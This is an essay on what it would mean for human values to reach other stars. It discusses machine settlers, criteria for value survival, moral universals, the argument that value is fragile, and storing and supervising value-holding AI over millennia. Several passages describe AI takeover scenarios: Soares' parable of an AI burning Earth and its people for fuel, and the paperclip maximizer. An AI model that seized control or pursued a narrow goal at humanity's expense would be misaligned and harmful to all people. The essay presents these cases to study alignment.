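# What it would mean for human values to reach other stars

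## The question, the four criteria and six test cases

Interstellar settlement is the proposed spread of people, machines or both from the Solar System to other stars. Nobody has attempted it. Five spacecraft (Pioneer 10 and 11, Voyager 1 and 2, and New Horizons) are moving fast enough to escape the Sun's gravity, but they carry no crew and none is aimed at a star. People who think about later and larger expeditions often ask whether human values would survive the trip, especially if machines do most of the travelling. Nobody can answer that without first defining survival. Two people can agree on every fact about a distant settlement and still disagree about whether human values reached it, because one is looking for familiar ideals and the other for descendants.

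Ordinary words can conceal some of the disagreement. In *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, Wright and Oman-Reagan (2017) recommend not calling a settlement in space a "colony", because of the word's history. They give the example of the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who argued in 1975 that aliens would have colonized the Galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". His "we" includes the colonizers but not the people they colonized. The phrase "human values" can conceal the same omission. Wright and Oman-Reagan also report that the biologist Danielle Lee asked the planners of a Mars settlement whose version of humanity they meant to save.

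### Why machines are the likeliest travellers

The first reason is distance. *Future stellar flybys of the Voyager and Pioneer spacecraft* (Bailer-Jones and Farnocchia, 2019) gives Voyager 1's final speed as 16.6 kilometres a second. At that speed, a craft would take more than 75,000 years to travel the present distance to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. Faster ships would shorten the journey, but a crew, unlike a machine, would still need food and air throughout.

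Distance also rules out steering the craft from Earth, because a message to Proxima and its reply would together take more than eight years. *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019), a post on the interstellar flight site Centauri Dreams, concludes that the earliest missions will almost certainly fly without a crew and rely on AI. The British Interplanetary Society had already assumed self-repair and autonomous operation in the 1970s, when it designed Project Daedalus, a probe to fly past Barnard's Star.

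Robert Bradbury, a theorist of AI and of the search for alien intelligence, went further. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) quotes his view that the only travellers fully adapted to space will be "pure information", by which he meant AI systems and human minds copied into software. Such minds can keep spare copies in case one is damaged in space, and they need little matter or energy. They could also travel as a signal at the speed of light, once a machine at the destination was ready to receive them. In a paper on AI for interstellar travel that both posts discuss, the engineer Andreas Hein and the novelist Stephen Baxter suggest sending an AI from star to star this way.

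These arguments support sending machines as scouts more strongly than sending them as founders. A machine that settles a star system must mine, refine and manufacture with what it finds there, and Hein and Baxter concede that the engineering problems of self-replication are still considerable. Machines might also prepare a planet for humans who come later. But the first payload (whatever travels to another star to start a settlement, whether records, machines, software minds, embryos or people) may well include nobody who acquired human values in the usual way, by growing up among humans.

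### What a value is, and what "reaching" could mean

A value is something a mind or society treats as worth pursuing or protecting for its own sake, and uses to judge outcomes. This excludes things that are merely useful, such as a starship's fuel, which matters to the crew only because they want to arrive. But something first wanted as a means can later become a value. In a comment under Centauri Dreams' second post, one reader imagined vast machine minds distantly descended from survey probes. The probes' builders would have wanted data for some further purpose, but the machine minds would no longer have that purpose. For them, gathering and transmitting data might be the supreme good, with survival and growth mattering only as aids to it.

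The definition doesn't specify what a mind must be made of. Anyone who holds that no machine can value anything has answered much of the question before examining any settlement, and should say so at the start. Under this definition, a society can also have a value that many of its members doubt. For example, a country can protect free speech through its courts and customs while half its citizens complain about it.

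"Reaching" can mean at least four things, and one value, peace, is enough to illustrate them. Voyager 1 carries a disc of sounds, pictures and greetings from Earth. According to the transcript in *Greetings from Earth*, Kurt Waldheim, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, says on the disc that humans step out into the universe "seeking only peace and friendship". What would it take for peace, as a value, to reach another star?

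- Recorded: an object there states or depicts the value. A disc with Waldheim's sentence on it is enough, whether or not anyone plays it.
- Held: someone there wants peace for its own sake and judges events by it.
- In control: those who want peace also decide what happens there, or the machinery that decides works towards peace.
- Realized: there is peace.

None of these guarantees the next. A library can preserve the ideals of a people who have died out. Settlers who want peace may live under rulers who do not, and rulers who want peace may still end up at war. The last can also occur without the others. Two settlements that have never heard of peace as an ideal will not fight if neither can reach the other.

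Which sense matters depends on what the person asking hopes for. A person who wants humanity to be remembered may be content with a record. A person who wants less cruelty in the universe needs that value to be realized, and may not mind who realizes it. Control has to mean control by minds at the destination. Arthur C. Clarke argued in a 1962 essay, which Wright and Oman-Reagan discuss, that distance would make settlements around other stars independent whether they liked it or not.

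### The four criteria

Each criterion singles out a different thing that might survive the journey.

- The content criterion: human values have arrived if the minds there hold the same values that humans hold.
- The reflection criterion: human values have arrived if the minds there examine and revise their values in the way humans do, whatever they conclude.
- The descent criterion: human values have arrived if the culture there was passed down from human culture, however much it has changed.
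- The endorsement criterion: human values have arrived if humans would approve of the minds there as their successors. A successor is a mind or society that takes over from humans, whether or not it is biologically human.

An emigrant family shows on a small scale how values can meet some of the four criteria and not others. A woman leaves her village, and her grandchildren grow up abroad. They may share none of the villagers' convictions and yet argue about right and wrong exactly as the villagers do. They may carry on the village's recipes and turns of phrase without ever asking what the villagers believed. In any of these cases, the old people at home may be proud or appalled. The question "Did the village's values survive?" therefore has four possible answers, one for each criterion, and more facts about the grandchildren would not reduce them to one.

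The wording has two gaps that need filling before anyone applies it. First, "the same values" leaves open how close the match must be. This matters a good deal if value fragility holds, the claim that a future optimized for slightly different values would be worth little by the original ones. Second, "the minds there" may not agree among themselves. Wright and Oman-Reagan warn against the "monocultural fallacy", which is treating an alien species as one civilization so uniform that a single description fits every member forever. A settlement of machines could be just as divided as a settlement of people, so a criterion has to specify whether all of them, most of them, or the ones in charge must match.

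### What makes a criterion usable

A criterion for whether human values have reached another star must exclude some outcomes. If the arrival of anything made on Earth counted, a dead probe or a bomb would qualify. Such a criterion is trivially met, meaning that almost any outcome satisfies it. A simple precaution is to name an outcome that is plainly a failure before looking at any real proposal, and to make sure the criterion excludes it.

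It is just as easy to set a criterion that is too strict. A criterion is impossible to meet if no outcome satisfies it, not even a future settled by ordinary humans. One example is the requirement that the minds there hold exactly the values of everyone alive today, with nothing added, dropped or given a different weight. People alive today disagree with one another, and their grandchildren will disagree with them, so human settlers from anywhere on Earth would fail. Ordinary human settlers serve as a control group. If they fail too, the criterion is measuring changes that time and distance would cause in anyone, and we can't use it to tell what difference the machines made.

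Checking whether a criterion is met also has to be possible, which requires a person or institution to do it, evidence they can obtain, and a rule for interpreting that evidence. The check needn't provide certainty, since people rarely have that even about their neighbours' values. But an observer can't check a criterion that depends on an inner quality with no outward sign. An observer on Earth also has to rely on old evidence, since news from even the nearest other star takes over four years to arrive.

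A criterion could pass all of these tests and still be worthless. "The minds there count in base ten" admits some settlements and excludes others, and one transmission could show which, but people who worry about the fate of human values don't care about arithmetic notation. The criterion must therefore track what they do care about. This is the hardest condition to apply, because they care about different things. President Jimmy Carter's message on the Voyager disc, reprinted in NASA's *Howdy, Strangers*, is mostly about lasting: "We are attempting to survive our time so we may live into yours." In his greeting, Waldheim offers to teach and hopes to be taught, which suggests that his aim was not to keep every value exactly as it was. A criterion built for Carter's wish might miss what Waldheim had in mind. The person asking the question has to decide which wish the criterion should serve,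 because no observation of a settlement can determine that.

Fixing one fault in a criterion can also create another. Loosening a criterion until human settlers meet it may let everything meet it. Replacing something hard to observe with something easier may leave a criterion that tests for something nobody minds losing.

### Six test cases

The six cases differ in what kind of minds, if any, are present and in how those minds are connected to Earth. Only the first case resembles anything that exists.

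Case A is a record. A disc like the one on Voyager 1 drifts near another star, intact, and nobody has played it.

The real disc is a gold-plated phonograph record that left Earth in 1977, and Voyager 2 carries an identical one. A committee under the astronomer Carl Sagan had about six months to fill it. NASA's *What are the contents of the Golden Record?* lists 115 images, natural sounds such as surf, thunder and whales, 90 minutes of music, and greetings in 55 languages, from Akkadian, which people spoke in Sumer some six thousand years ago, to Wu, a modern Chinese dialect. The disc travels with a cartridge, a needle and instructions in symbols. Some of its contents state values outright, as when Carter writes of hope, determination and good will. A listener would have to infer values from other parts, such as a Beethoven symphony, a Navajo night chant or the sound of a kiss. Including so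 many languages made the disc harder for a stranger to decipher, and NASA takes this as a sign that the message was meant as much for people on Earth as for anyone else.

In November 2026, after 49 years of flight, Voyager 1 became the first spacecraft to travel a light-day from Earth, about 26 billion kilometres, as Cyprus Mail's *NASA probe achieves light-day milestone and is ‘not done yet’* (2026) reports. It may have enough power to stay in contact with Earth for another three or four years. It will then coast on without contact, and in about 40,000 years it will pass Gliese 445, a small star now some 17 light-years away. NASA's *It’s Reaching for the Stars* puts the distance of that pass at 1.7 light-years, and JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the mission, puts it at 1.6. Bailer-Jones and Farnocchia, who traced the paths of millions of stars with newer position data, calculate that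 the pass will come in 44,000 years, at about 1.9 light-years. By any of these figures, the disc it carries will stay at least 100,000 times as far from Gliese 445 as the Earth is from the Sun. In his message, Carter expected the disc to last a billion years. Sagan thought that someone would play it only if advanced spacefaring civilizations exist between the stars.

The other five cases are inventions, though some of them have relatives in the literature on starships.

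- Case B is a fixed list. Machines run a settlement according to a list of human values that their makers wrote before launch, and they cannot alter it. The nearest design in Hein and Baxter's scheme is the "Explorer" probe, which may repair and adapt its equipment but works towards a highly specified set of goals.
- Case C is a settlement of machine minds that reason about values as humans do: they weigh reasons, notice inconsistencies, argue, and sometimes change their minds. They may end up rejecting values that their makers held dear. Hein and Baxter's "Philosopher" probe has a similar freedom, since it could rewrite any part of its own program and even set its own goals, but nothing in that design requires it to think like a human.
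- Case D is a settlement of children. Machines carry frozen embryos to another star, bring them to birth and raise them, an option that Centauri Dreams mentions as a way to found a human settlement without human passengers. The children are biologically human, but they receive no human culture: no stories, customs, laws or history from Earth.
- Case E is a machine civilization 10,000 years old. Its earliest ancestors were AI systems that learned from human text, and each generation built and taught the next without a break. A visitor from Earth would recognize nothing in its language, its institutions or its aims.
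- Case F is an alien society. It evolved on its own world, has never had any contact with Earth, and owes nothing to humans. It prizes what humans prize, such as kindness, fairness, knowledge, beauty and the care of the young.

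## Deciding which values count and how closely they must match

Applying the content criterion to a settlement requires a written list of human values. Whoever writes it must decide whose values to include and how specifically to describe them. A careless choice on either point can determine the result before anyone has examined the settlement.

### Whose values

One place to begin is with the values all human societies share. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the recurring problems of cooperation. They used game theory, particularly games in which all players can gain at once, to identify those problems and predict which kinds of behaviour people everywhere would call good. They predicted seven: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring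 to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting what others already possess.

The team then turned to ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living among a people. They covered 60 societies and, as Quartz reports in *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, more than 600 sources. Wherever a passage morally judged one of the seven behaviours, they recorded whether the judgement was favourable, and it was in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where a person could win admiration by stealing openly, because it showed dominance. Curry told Quartz, "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code."

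That is strong evidence for a shared core, but the core is smaller than Curry's remark suggests. The researchers chose the seven behaviours from their theory before they read the ethnographies, so the study couldn't show whether societies agree about curiosity, beauty or the treatment of animals. The ethnographies didn't mention all seven behaviours for every society, and the researchers counted a missing mention neither for nor against the theory. The study also recorded whether people approve of a behaviour, but not how much they would give up for it. Two societies can both approve of loyalty to kin and of fair division, and still disagree about a judge who acquits his brother.

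Surveys that ask people to rate values find this kind of disagreement. In a supplement to the study, Curry and colleagues summarize one in which 40 samples of about 200 students and teachers each, from 20 countries, rated 56 values on a scale from -1 to 7. Four types of value were nearly universal: conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (roughly, concern for all people and for nature). But tradition, conformity and benevolence mattered more in communal societies, while self-direction, stimulation and universalism mattered more in "contractual" ones, where people deal with each other more by agreement than by inherited ties. Students and teachers aren't typical of their countries, so the survey is better evidence that priorities differ than of how much they differ.

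Differences like these can lead people to judge the same world in opposite ways. An essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), lists what people with various moral outlooks would consider a catastrophe today. Opponents of abortion would point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans to the children who die of preventable diseases and the laws that stop people from moving between countries. Socialists would point to inequality and the alienation of workers, and conservatives to falling marriage rates and sex outside marriage. A list of "human values" written from any one of these outlooks would disqualify a large part of living humanity.

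A list of human values could include only those that every society accepts. Few people would object to it, but it would leave out much of what many of them care about most. A list of everything that any human values would contradict itself, since it would have to include both open borders and closed ones. A majority vote would make the result depend on birth rates and on the year of the vote. The simplest policy is to use the values of whoever launches the payload, but then "human values" means the values of one agency or company, and Danielle Lee's question to the Mars planners about whose version of humanity they meant to save applies in full.

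People also hold some values they wish they didn't. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter named Roko gave the example of hostility between groups. He wrote that people are most motivated when they have someone to fear and hate, and that most of his readers would get rid of this if they could. An accurate description of human values would have to include this hostility. Most people who hope that human values will reach the stars presumably have a more flattering list in mind, and they should say so, because a settlement without group hatred would be closer to their list but further from the accurate one.

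No way of choosing which values count is neutral, but the author of a list can at least state where it comes from. Others can check and dispute a list described as "what most people in most countries valued in 2026", which they can't do if it is described only as "human values".

### How much detail

A short list of values such as "care, fairness, curiosity" is trivially met, because so many possible societies would satisfy it. A settlement would pass even if its thousand rulers cared only for one another, chose victims from the rest of the population by fair lottery, and studied how the victims died out of curiosity. Many historical societies would pass too. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that most people since the beginning of agriculture have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. People in those societies also loved their children,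 argued about fair shares and wondered about the stars.

A long and exact list has the opposite fault. Gallup, the American polling organization, found that 4% of adults in the United States approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Someone who was 20 in 1958 was 83 in 2021. The two figures don't show how much of the rise came from people changing their minds and how much from younger generations replacing older ones. Gallup also changed the wording of the question over the years, and some respondents may say what they think an interviewer wants to hear, but a rise of 90 percentage points is far too large for either to explain.

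This is value drift, a change over time in what a mind or society values, whether or not for good reasons. Nearly all Americans of 1958 would fail a list that includes approval of such marriages, and their descendants would fail a list written in 1958. Ordinary human settlers could fail in the same way within a lifetime, so an exact list is impossible to meet.

Approving of a kind of marriage is arguably not a value at all. Some Americans probably valued fairness in both years and came to understand better what it required. Others in 1958 presumably wanted the races kept apart for its own sake, and their descendants do not. Whether American values survived those 63 years therefore depends on how we word the list of values. They survived if the list includes "fairness" but not if it includes "racial equality in marriage," and we couldn't settle which list to use by more polling.

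A usable list therefore has to include some details and leave out others. It makes sense to include those whose loss would ruin the outcome, if anyone can identify them.

### The argument that value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes about the dangers of AI, thinks there are many such details. In *Value is Fragile*, he claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to judge and revise their morals.

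Yudkowsky supports the claim with three imagined minds, each of which has almost all human values but lacks one. One mind lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these. The last mind places no value on conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible. He also says that more than one such omission would be fatal on its own, though not every one would.

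Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone would not lead a mind to see endless repetition as pointless. He thinks the opposite view confuses novelty as a means with novelty as an end. Any efficient mind has to explore alternatives until it finds a good one, but most such minds would then stick with it and explore very little. Humans also want new things for their own sake, a peculiarity that evolution happened to produce. A mind without that desire would not be making an error by its own standards, and greater intelligence would only help it repeat itself more efficiently. His usual example is a universe covered in paperclips by a machine whose only goal is to make them.

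These examples don't show how far the argument extends. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general principle behind them, and the closest he finds is the "extremal" form of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable when people start to use it as a target. Exam results are a fair guide to what pupils know until a school does everything it can to raise them, and then they mostly reflect training for exams. The extremal form concerns what happens when the pressure on a measure becomes enormous.

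As Carlsmith reconstructs it, the argument starts with a true standard of value and a slightly wrong one. Over the familiar range of outcomes, whatever scores well on one tends to score well on the other. A very powerful agent chooses from a far larger range, including arrangements of matter nobody has seen, and over that range the correlation no longer holds. Scoring highest on the wrong standard is then no evidence of true value, so we should expect such an outcome to be worth about as much as a random arrangement of matter, which is roughly nothing.

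The weak step is the assumption that the two standards stop correlating completely at the extreme, which a slight difference between them doesn't guarantee. Carlsmith himself says that the argument is not airtight, and that somebody would have to say much more about when and why the correlation fails. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples are all rather specific kinds of slight difference. Each one deletes something, such as the sense of boredom. Yudkowsky has made a broader claim elsewhere, which Carlsmith quotes, that if one starts from an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it, the value of the result falls off rapidly. The examples don't support that claim, because they don't show what happens when a trait is only slightly weakened.

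### Two goods and one budget

To see why the difference matters, suppose a settlement divides one unit of resources between discovery and enjoyment, in shares x and y, where x + y = 1. If the true value of the result is √(xy), the best division is x = y = 0.5, which gives a value of 0.5.

Suppose an agent with slightly wrong values is in charge. It cares about both goods but gives discovery too much weight, so it maximizes x^0.6·y^0.4. Because these exponents add up to one, its best shares equal the exponents, and it chooses x = 0.6 and y = 0.4. Although the agent fully optimizes the wrong goal, the true value of its choice is √0.24, about 0.49, which is 98% of the maximum.

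A different agent leaves out enjoyment and maximizes x. It chooses x = 1 and y = 0, so the true value is zero. The agent takes everything from y because any resources left there could have gone to x, and it would do this even if it didn't dislike enjoyment.

The result changes if the true value is x + y, because one good can then replace the other unit for unit. Every division of the budget has the same value, so the agent that leaves out y loses nothing. Other standards fall in between. The table gives the percentage of the greatest possible value that remains when an agent divides the budget 60:40, 90:10 or 100:0.

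| True value | 60:40 | 90:10 | 100:0 (y left out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| √x + √y | 99% | 89% | 71% |
| √(xy) | 98% | 60% | 0% |
| the smaller of x and y | 80% | 20% | 0% |

So the damage an error does depends less on its size than on its kind (a wrong weight or a missing value) and on whether the goods can substitute for each other. When the true value is √(xy), an agent that splits resources 90:10 has its priorities badly wrong but still keeps more than half of the achievable value. An agent that leaves out one of the goods keeps nothing, though its values may differ from the ideal by only one missing line in a long description. Size still matters somewhat, because a 99:1 split keeps only 20%, so an extreme error in weight approaches an omission.

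The same example shows how a measure can work well for centuries and then fail. If rich societies have plenty of both discovery and enjoyment, and poor ones have little of either, then ranking societies by discovery alone gives the right order. The ranking fails only when some agent becomes able to take all the resources that support enjoyment and use them for discovery.

More goods make the problem worse if they multiply. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. They also consider futures whose value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A future better than 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48, and one better than three-quarters of them is worth 0.034. If the factors were added instead, one bad score out of five could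 lower the total by at most a fifth of the maximum.

Consciousness seems to be a value that multiplies the others, since a further million discoveries don't seem to help if nobody experiences anything. Music and poetry look more like substitutes, because a civilization with superb music and no poetry has lost something but far from everything. Boredom is harder to classify. Someone who thinks bliss is good even on its billionth repetition will say that losing variety removes a little of the future's value, while Yudkowsky will say it removes all of it. They can agree on every fact about the settlement and still disagree, so the disagreement is moral, and anyone listing the values that count has to take a side.

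### Whether other humans would pass

The Goodhart argument isn't specific to machines, so Carlsmith asks what it implies about other people. Some of his friends would accept a future that repeated the best experience over and over, or one in which people had wonderful experiences inside a machine but no contact with reality. By Yudkowsky's account, either attitude destroys all value, and if the friends still held it after careful thought, they would be no better than the paperclip machine.

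People who agree about nearly everything today could also diverge under the same pressure. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think alike and read the same blogs. Carlsmith suggests that, with unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. He borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. In the middle of the route, any train will do because they all stop at the same stations, but further out one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

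MacAskill and Moorhouse find the same pattern in theories of what makes a life go well. One theory counts only pleasant and unpleasant experience, another counts satisfied desires, and a third adds goods such as knowledge and friendship. At present, all three imply that we should help people in much the same ways, because money, education and health improve lives under each theory. But a civilization able to design new minds could fill its worlds with permanently blissful machines that know nothing and have no friends. This would be close to perfect if only the quality of experience matters, but would lose almost everything of value if knowledge and friendship matter too.

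Carlsmith extends the reasoning to changes within one person over time. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion leaves someone with slightly different values. If every small difference is fatal, that person can't trust who they will be next year, and the only safe ruler of the universe is their present self. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he notes that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips, and he warns against judging people or AIs by what they would do with absolute power over everything. He argues that anyone who rejects the absurd conclusion has to say which premise to weaken.

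The two-goods example suggests that people who differ only in how they weight the same values are not ruinous to each other, even when each optimizes without restraint. Suppose two people both measure value as a product of discovery and enjoyment, but one weights them 0.7 and 0.3 and the other 0.3 and 0.7. If either gets exactly the world he wants, the other still gets 71% of what he could have had. The threat comes from values that leave out something another person cares about. It is real between Yudkowsky and the friends who would do without variety, and between the two kinds of utilitarian, but it need not extend to everyone who ranks liberty above tradition.

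Two other possible solutions have their own problems. People's values might converge if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith calls that a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and it belongs with the reflection criterion. A settlement could also have many centres of power, so that no single agent could take the whole budget. This protects a value only if somebody with power holds it, so y would still get nothing if nobody in charge cared about it.

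### Whether changed descendants would pass

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar complaint about change over generations in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He was responding to the September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Hanson's paraphrase, the book makes two claims. The first is that knowing how a mind arose, through natural selection or through training on data, does little to help predict what it will want in new circumstances. For example, nobody could have predicted from human evolution that people would like ice cream, calorie-free sweeteners or sex with contraception. The second is that joyful or otherwise valuable states of mind are rare among possible minds, so any such process is unlikely to produce them.

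Hanson objects that the book's argument applies to any descendants who change through something like selection or training, including biological ones. He divides future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", who will be stronger than us and whose wants we can't predict. By the book's reasoning, they will kill us, so we must prevent them from ever existing. He adds drily that if neither side will be happy anyway, it is hard to see why anyone should care.

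Some people told him that AI differs because it will change faster. He answered that human culture also changes quickly, and that what matters is how much the creatures live through, not how many years pass. Others said that human desires are less pliable, but he sees little difference because culture makes humans quite pliable. The charge has particular force for interstellar settlement. A crew that spent centuries in transit and millennia on a new world would have ample time to change, even without machine minds.

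Hanson doubts three of the claims he finds in the book: that joy is rare among minds, that past training or selection predicts nothing, and that all human influence on AI must happen early and then end. The claim about joy matters most for the content criterion. If most minds capable of settling a star would have conscious, enjoyable lives, the most damaging omission on Yudkowsky's list is unlikely. But Hanson says only that joy seems likely to be common, and nobody has a sample of alien or advanced machine minds to check this against.

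Under a later copy of Hanson's post, Falk Lieder wrote that the taste for ice cream was foreseeable, because evolution gave animals simple detectors for useful things such as energy-rich food, and a simple detector will respond to anything new that resembles its target closely enough. Erich Grunewald replied that this doesn't work for poetry, chess, comedy or monasticism, which nobody could have derived from natural selection. Both can be right, since a designer might foresee that the minds in a settlement will pursue imitations of what their makers wanted and still be unable to say which imitations. Grunewald's examples also show that unpredictable change in what a creature wants isn't always a loss by the standards of those who come later. Monks and chess masters do little to spread their genes, but people count poetry and comedy among the best things they have.

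A commenter under Hanson's original post defended the book by comparison with engine design. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, and random changes to a blueprint will ruin one, but a knowledgeable engineer can change an engine and make it better. In the same way, beings who love fun can deliberately create others like them.

The distinction between guided and random change is sound, and it fits what Yudkowsky wrote about metamorals. He argued that a mind needs a standard of improvement to change for the better, and that ours exists only in human brains. Descendants who revise their morals by standards they got from us have kept the inheritance, however strange the results look. The comparison leaves open how much human change has been guided. Campaigners argued for decades that laws against interracial marriage were unjust, and judges and voters listened, so that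 change looks at least partly guided. But tastes, manners and ideas of honour have often shifted without anyone choosing the direction. Hanson's objection stands for that sort of change, and it applies to human settlers as much as to machines.

### Values that are not partial to humans

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and minds whose values are nothing like ours. They reject the common reading of the fragility argument as a plea on behalf of the human species. They think humanity should build superintelligent machines one day, after learning far more about how to do it, and they describe a civilization locked forever into the values of 21st-century humans as "outright dystopian". In his earlier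 essay, Yudkowsky describes a good outcome as a galaxy of beings who look nothing like us and pursue aims he could never understand.

They dispute the idea that such a galaxy will come about by itself. Wanting a varied universe full of other people's strange projects is itself a value, and most possible minds don't have it. A mind that lacks it and gains sole control has no reason to leave room for anyone else. People who like diversity therefore can't hand everything over to a mind that would abolish it, which the pair call a cosmic paradox of tolerance.

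Soares uses a parable to challenge the hope that complex minds will at least produce complex and therefore interesting worlds. In his story, an AI burns the Earth and its people for fuel and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures perform exaggerated dances. No two of the puppets' speeches are alike, but nobody is watching, because the AI has no feelings and has long since taken itself apart. The shows are complex by any technical measure, so they would meet a requirement for complexity even though they have no audience.

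These replies refute the charge that the two men favour human bodies or customs. They do less to answer Carlsmith, because not all humans love diversity either. Yudkowsky himself says that only some humans want to embrace many varieties of mind. An emperor who wants every planet to speak his language and worship his god holds a recognizably human value, but he fails the cosmopolitan standard. Anyone who adopts that standard is asking whether the values of one broad-minded group of humans have arrived, rather than human values in general, which is a good question as long as they admit the narrower scope.

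The cosmopolitan reply also affects who has to hold the listed values. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a flourishing civilization might one day choose, with suitable safeguards, to create some minds that care nothing for variety or consciousness, as an interesting addition. They object to giving such a mind absolute power. A settlement can therefore include minds that don't hold the listed values and still pass as a whole, as long as those minds aren't in control.

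### Writing a usable list

Near the end of his essay, Yudkowsky offers something close to a list of intermediate length. He suggests that even people who think of themselves as free of human prejudice would want a civilization of conscious beings who learn, discover and choose freely. The beings' experiences would be enjoyable, varied and about something besides their own pleasure. This list is far more demanding than "care, fairness, curiosity", since it excludes the replayed moment, the dream machine and the puppet show. But it sets no requirements for marriage, religion or body shape, so Americans of 1958 and of 2021 could both meet it.

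It would still fail Carlsmith's friends who see nothing wrong with endless repetition. The author of a list can either keep a disputed item like this and accept that some living humans fail, or move it to a second list of things that would be good to have but aren't required. To decide, the author can imagine a settlement that has everything else in abundance but none of this one thing, and ask whether more of the rest could make up for the lack. If it could, the item doesn't have to be a requirement.

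The list also needs limits on how much the relative importance of the required items can vary, and the range found among humans is a natural choice. Suppose that human societies weigh discovery against enjoyment anywhere from 30:70 to 70:30. A settlement that weighs them at 65:35 is within that range, so it would be odd to say that human values had failed to reach it. A settlement at 95:5 has gone beyond anything humans have tried, and the case for calling its values human is much weaker, even though it includes every required value. Surveys like the one in 20 countries could supply the real ranges if researchers asked people what they would give up for each value as well as how highly they rate it.

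## Judging whether stored values are still held and acted on

To meet the content criterion, the minds in control of a settlement must hold the listed values and act on them, because a written list has no effect by itself. They must still be doing so when somebody checks, perhaps tens of thousands of years after launch, which is longer than any human institution has lasted.

Machines might do better. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence would allow an institution to pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that performs every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Pursuing values for that long would be a form of lock-in, an event that leaves far fewer long-term outcomes likely than before. They claim only that this is feasible,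 not that anyone will do it. They also expect that people could learn to build AI with the values they intend, given enough time and money.

### Storing a mind instead of a text

Writing preserves too little of people's values to show how they would judge new situations. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies create, because they didn't record enough of their views. A list of values that includes "fairness" has the same defect, since a settlement couldn't use it to work out how to divide something its founders never imagined.

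They propose storing whole minds, which others could question later. One option is an emulation, a copy of a particular human brain in software. Another is an AI that spends a long time with the founders before launch, discussing how their values apply to a wide range of awkward cases. They prefer the AI, partly because human goals are often selfish, so two copies of the same person could come into conflict if each pursued its own happiness.

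### Correcting copying errors

A mind in software is a long string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, and any storage device occasionally corrupts a bit. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and accept the value that most of them show. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong. A majority vote of three copies fails if two or three of them are wrong, and the probability of that is

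3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

With five copies, at least three have to be wrong, which happens about 0.001% of the time. The last column of the table shows why even percentages this small matter in a large file.

| Copies of each bit | Chance that the vote is wrong | Wrong bits in a file of a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 billion |
| 3 | 0.03% | 300 million |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10 million |
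| 7 | 0.00003% | 340,000 |

With 21 copies, the chance of any wrong bit in the whole file is about 1 in 30,000. Other error-correcting codes can protect long messages with far fewer extra bits than plain repetition. A similar method protects calculations by running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing the most common result to the next step.

Copies also need regular repair. Suppose a stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping in any one century. If nobody repairs five copies for 10,000 years, each copy of the bit has a 43% chance of being wrong, and a majority vote has a 38% chance of failing. If a machine compares the copies every century and rewrites any that disagree with the majority, the chance of failure falls to about 0.1%.

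These figures assume that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one copy doesn't make an error in another more likely. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a meteor that hits a computer and destroys every bit in it. If the chance of such an event is 0.1%, a thousand copies in that computer are no safer than five. They propose keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that are lost. Only a catastrophe that reached all of those places, or a deliberate act, could then destroy the record.

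Copies around several stars would be safer still from accidents. But distance wouldn't protect against a fault that every copy had at launch, such as a mistake in the repair program. Apart from such shared faults, the case for exact storage is strong.

### Consulting the original mind

The machines that run a settlement have to learn as they work, and what they learn may change their values. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore store the original mind and start a fresh copy for each hard case. The copy would learn only the facts it needed to give a ruling. Other copies with little experience would supervise the working machines, test them often, and reset them to an earlier state where the job allowed it.

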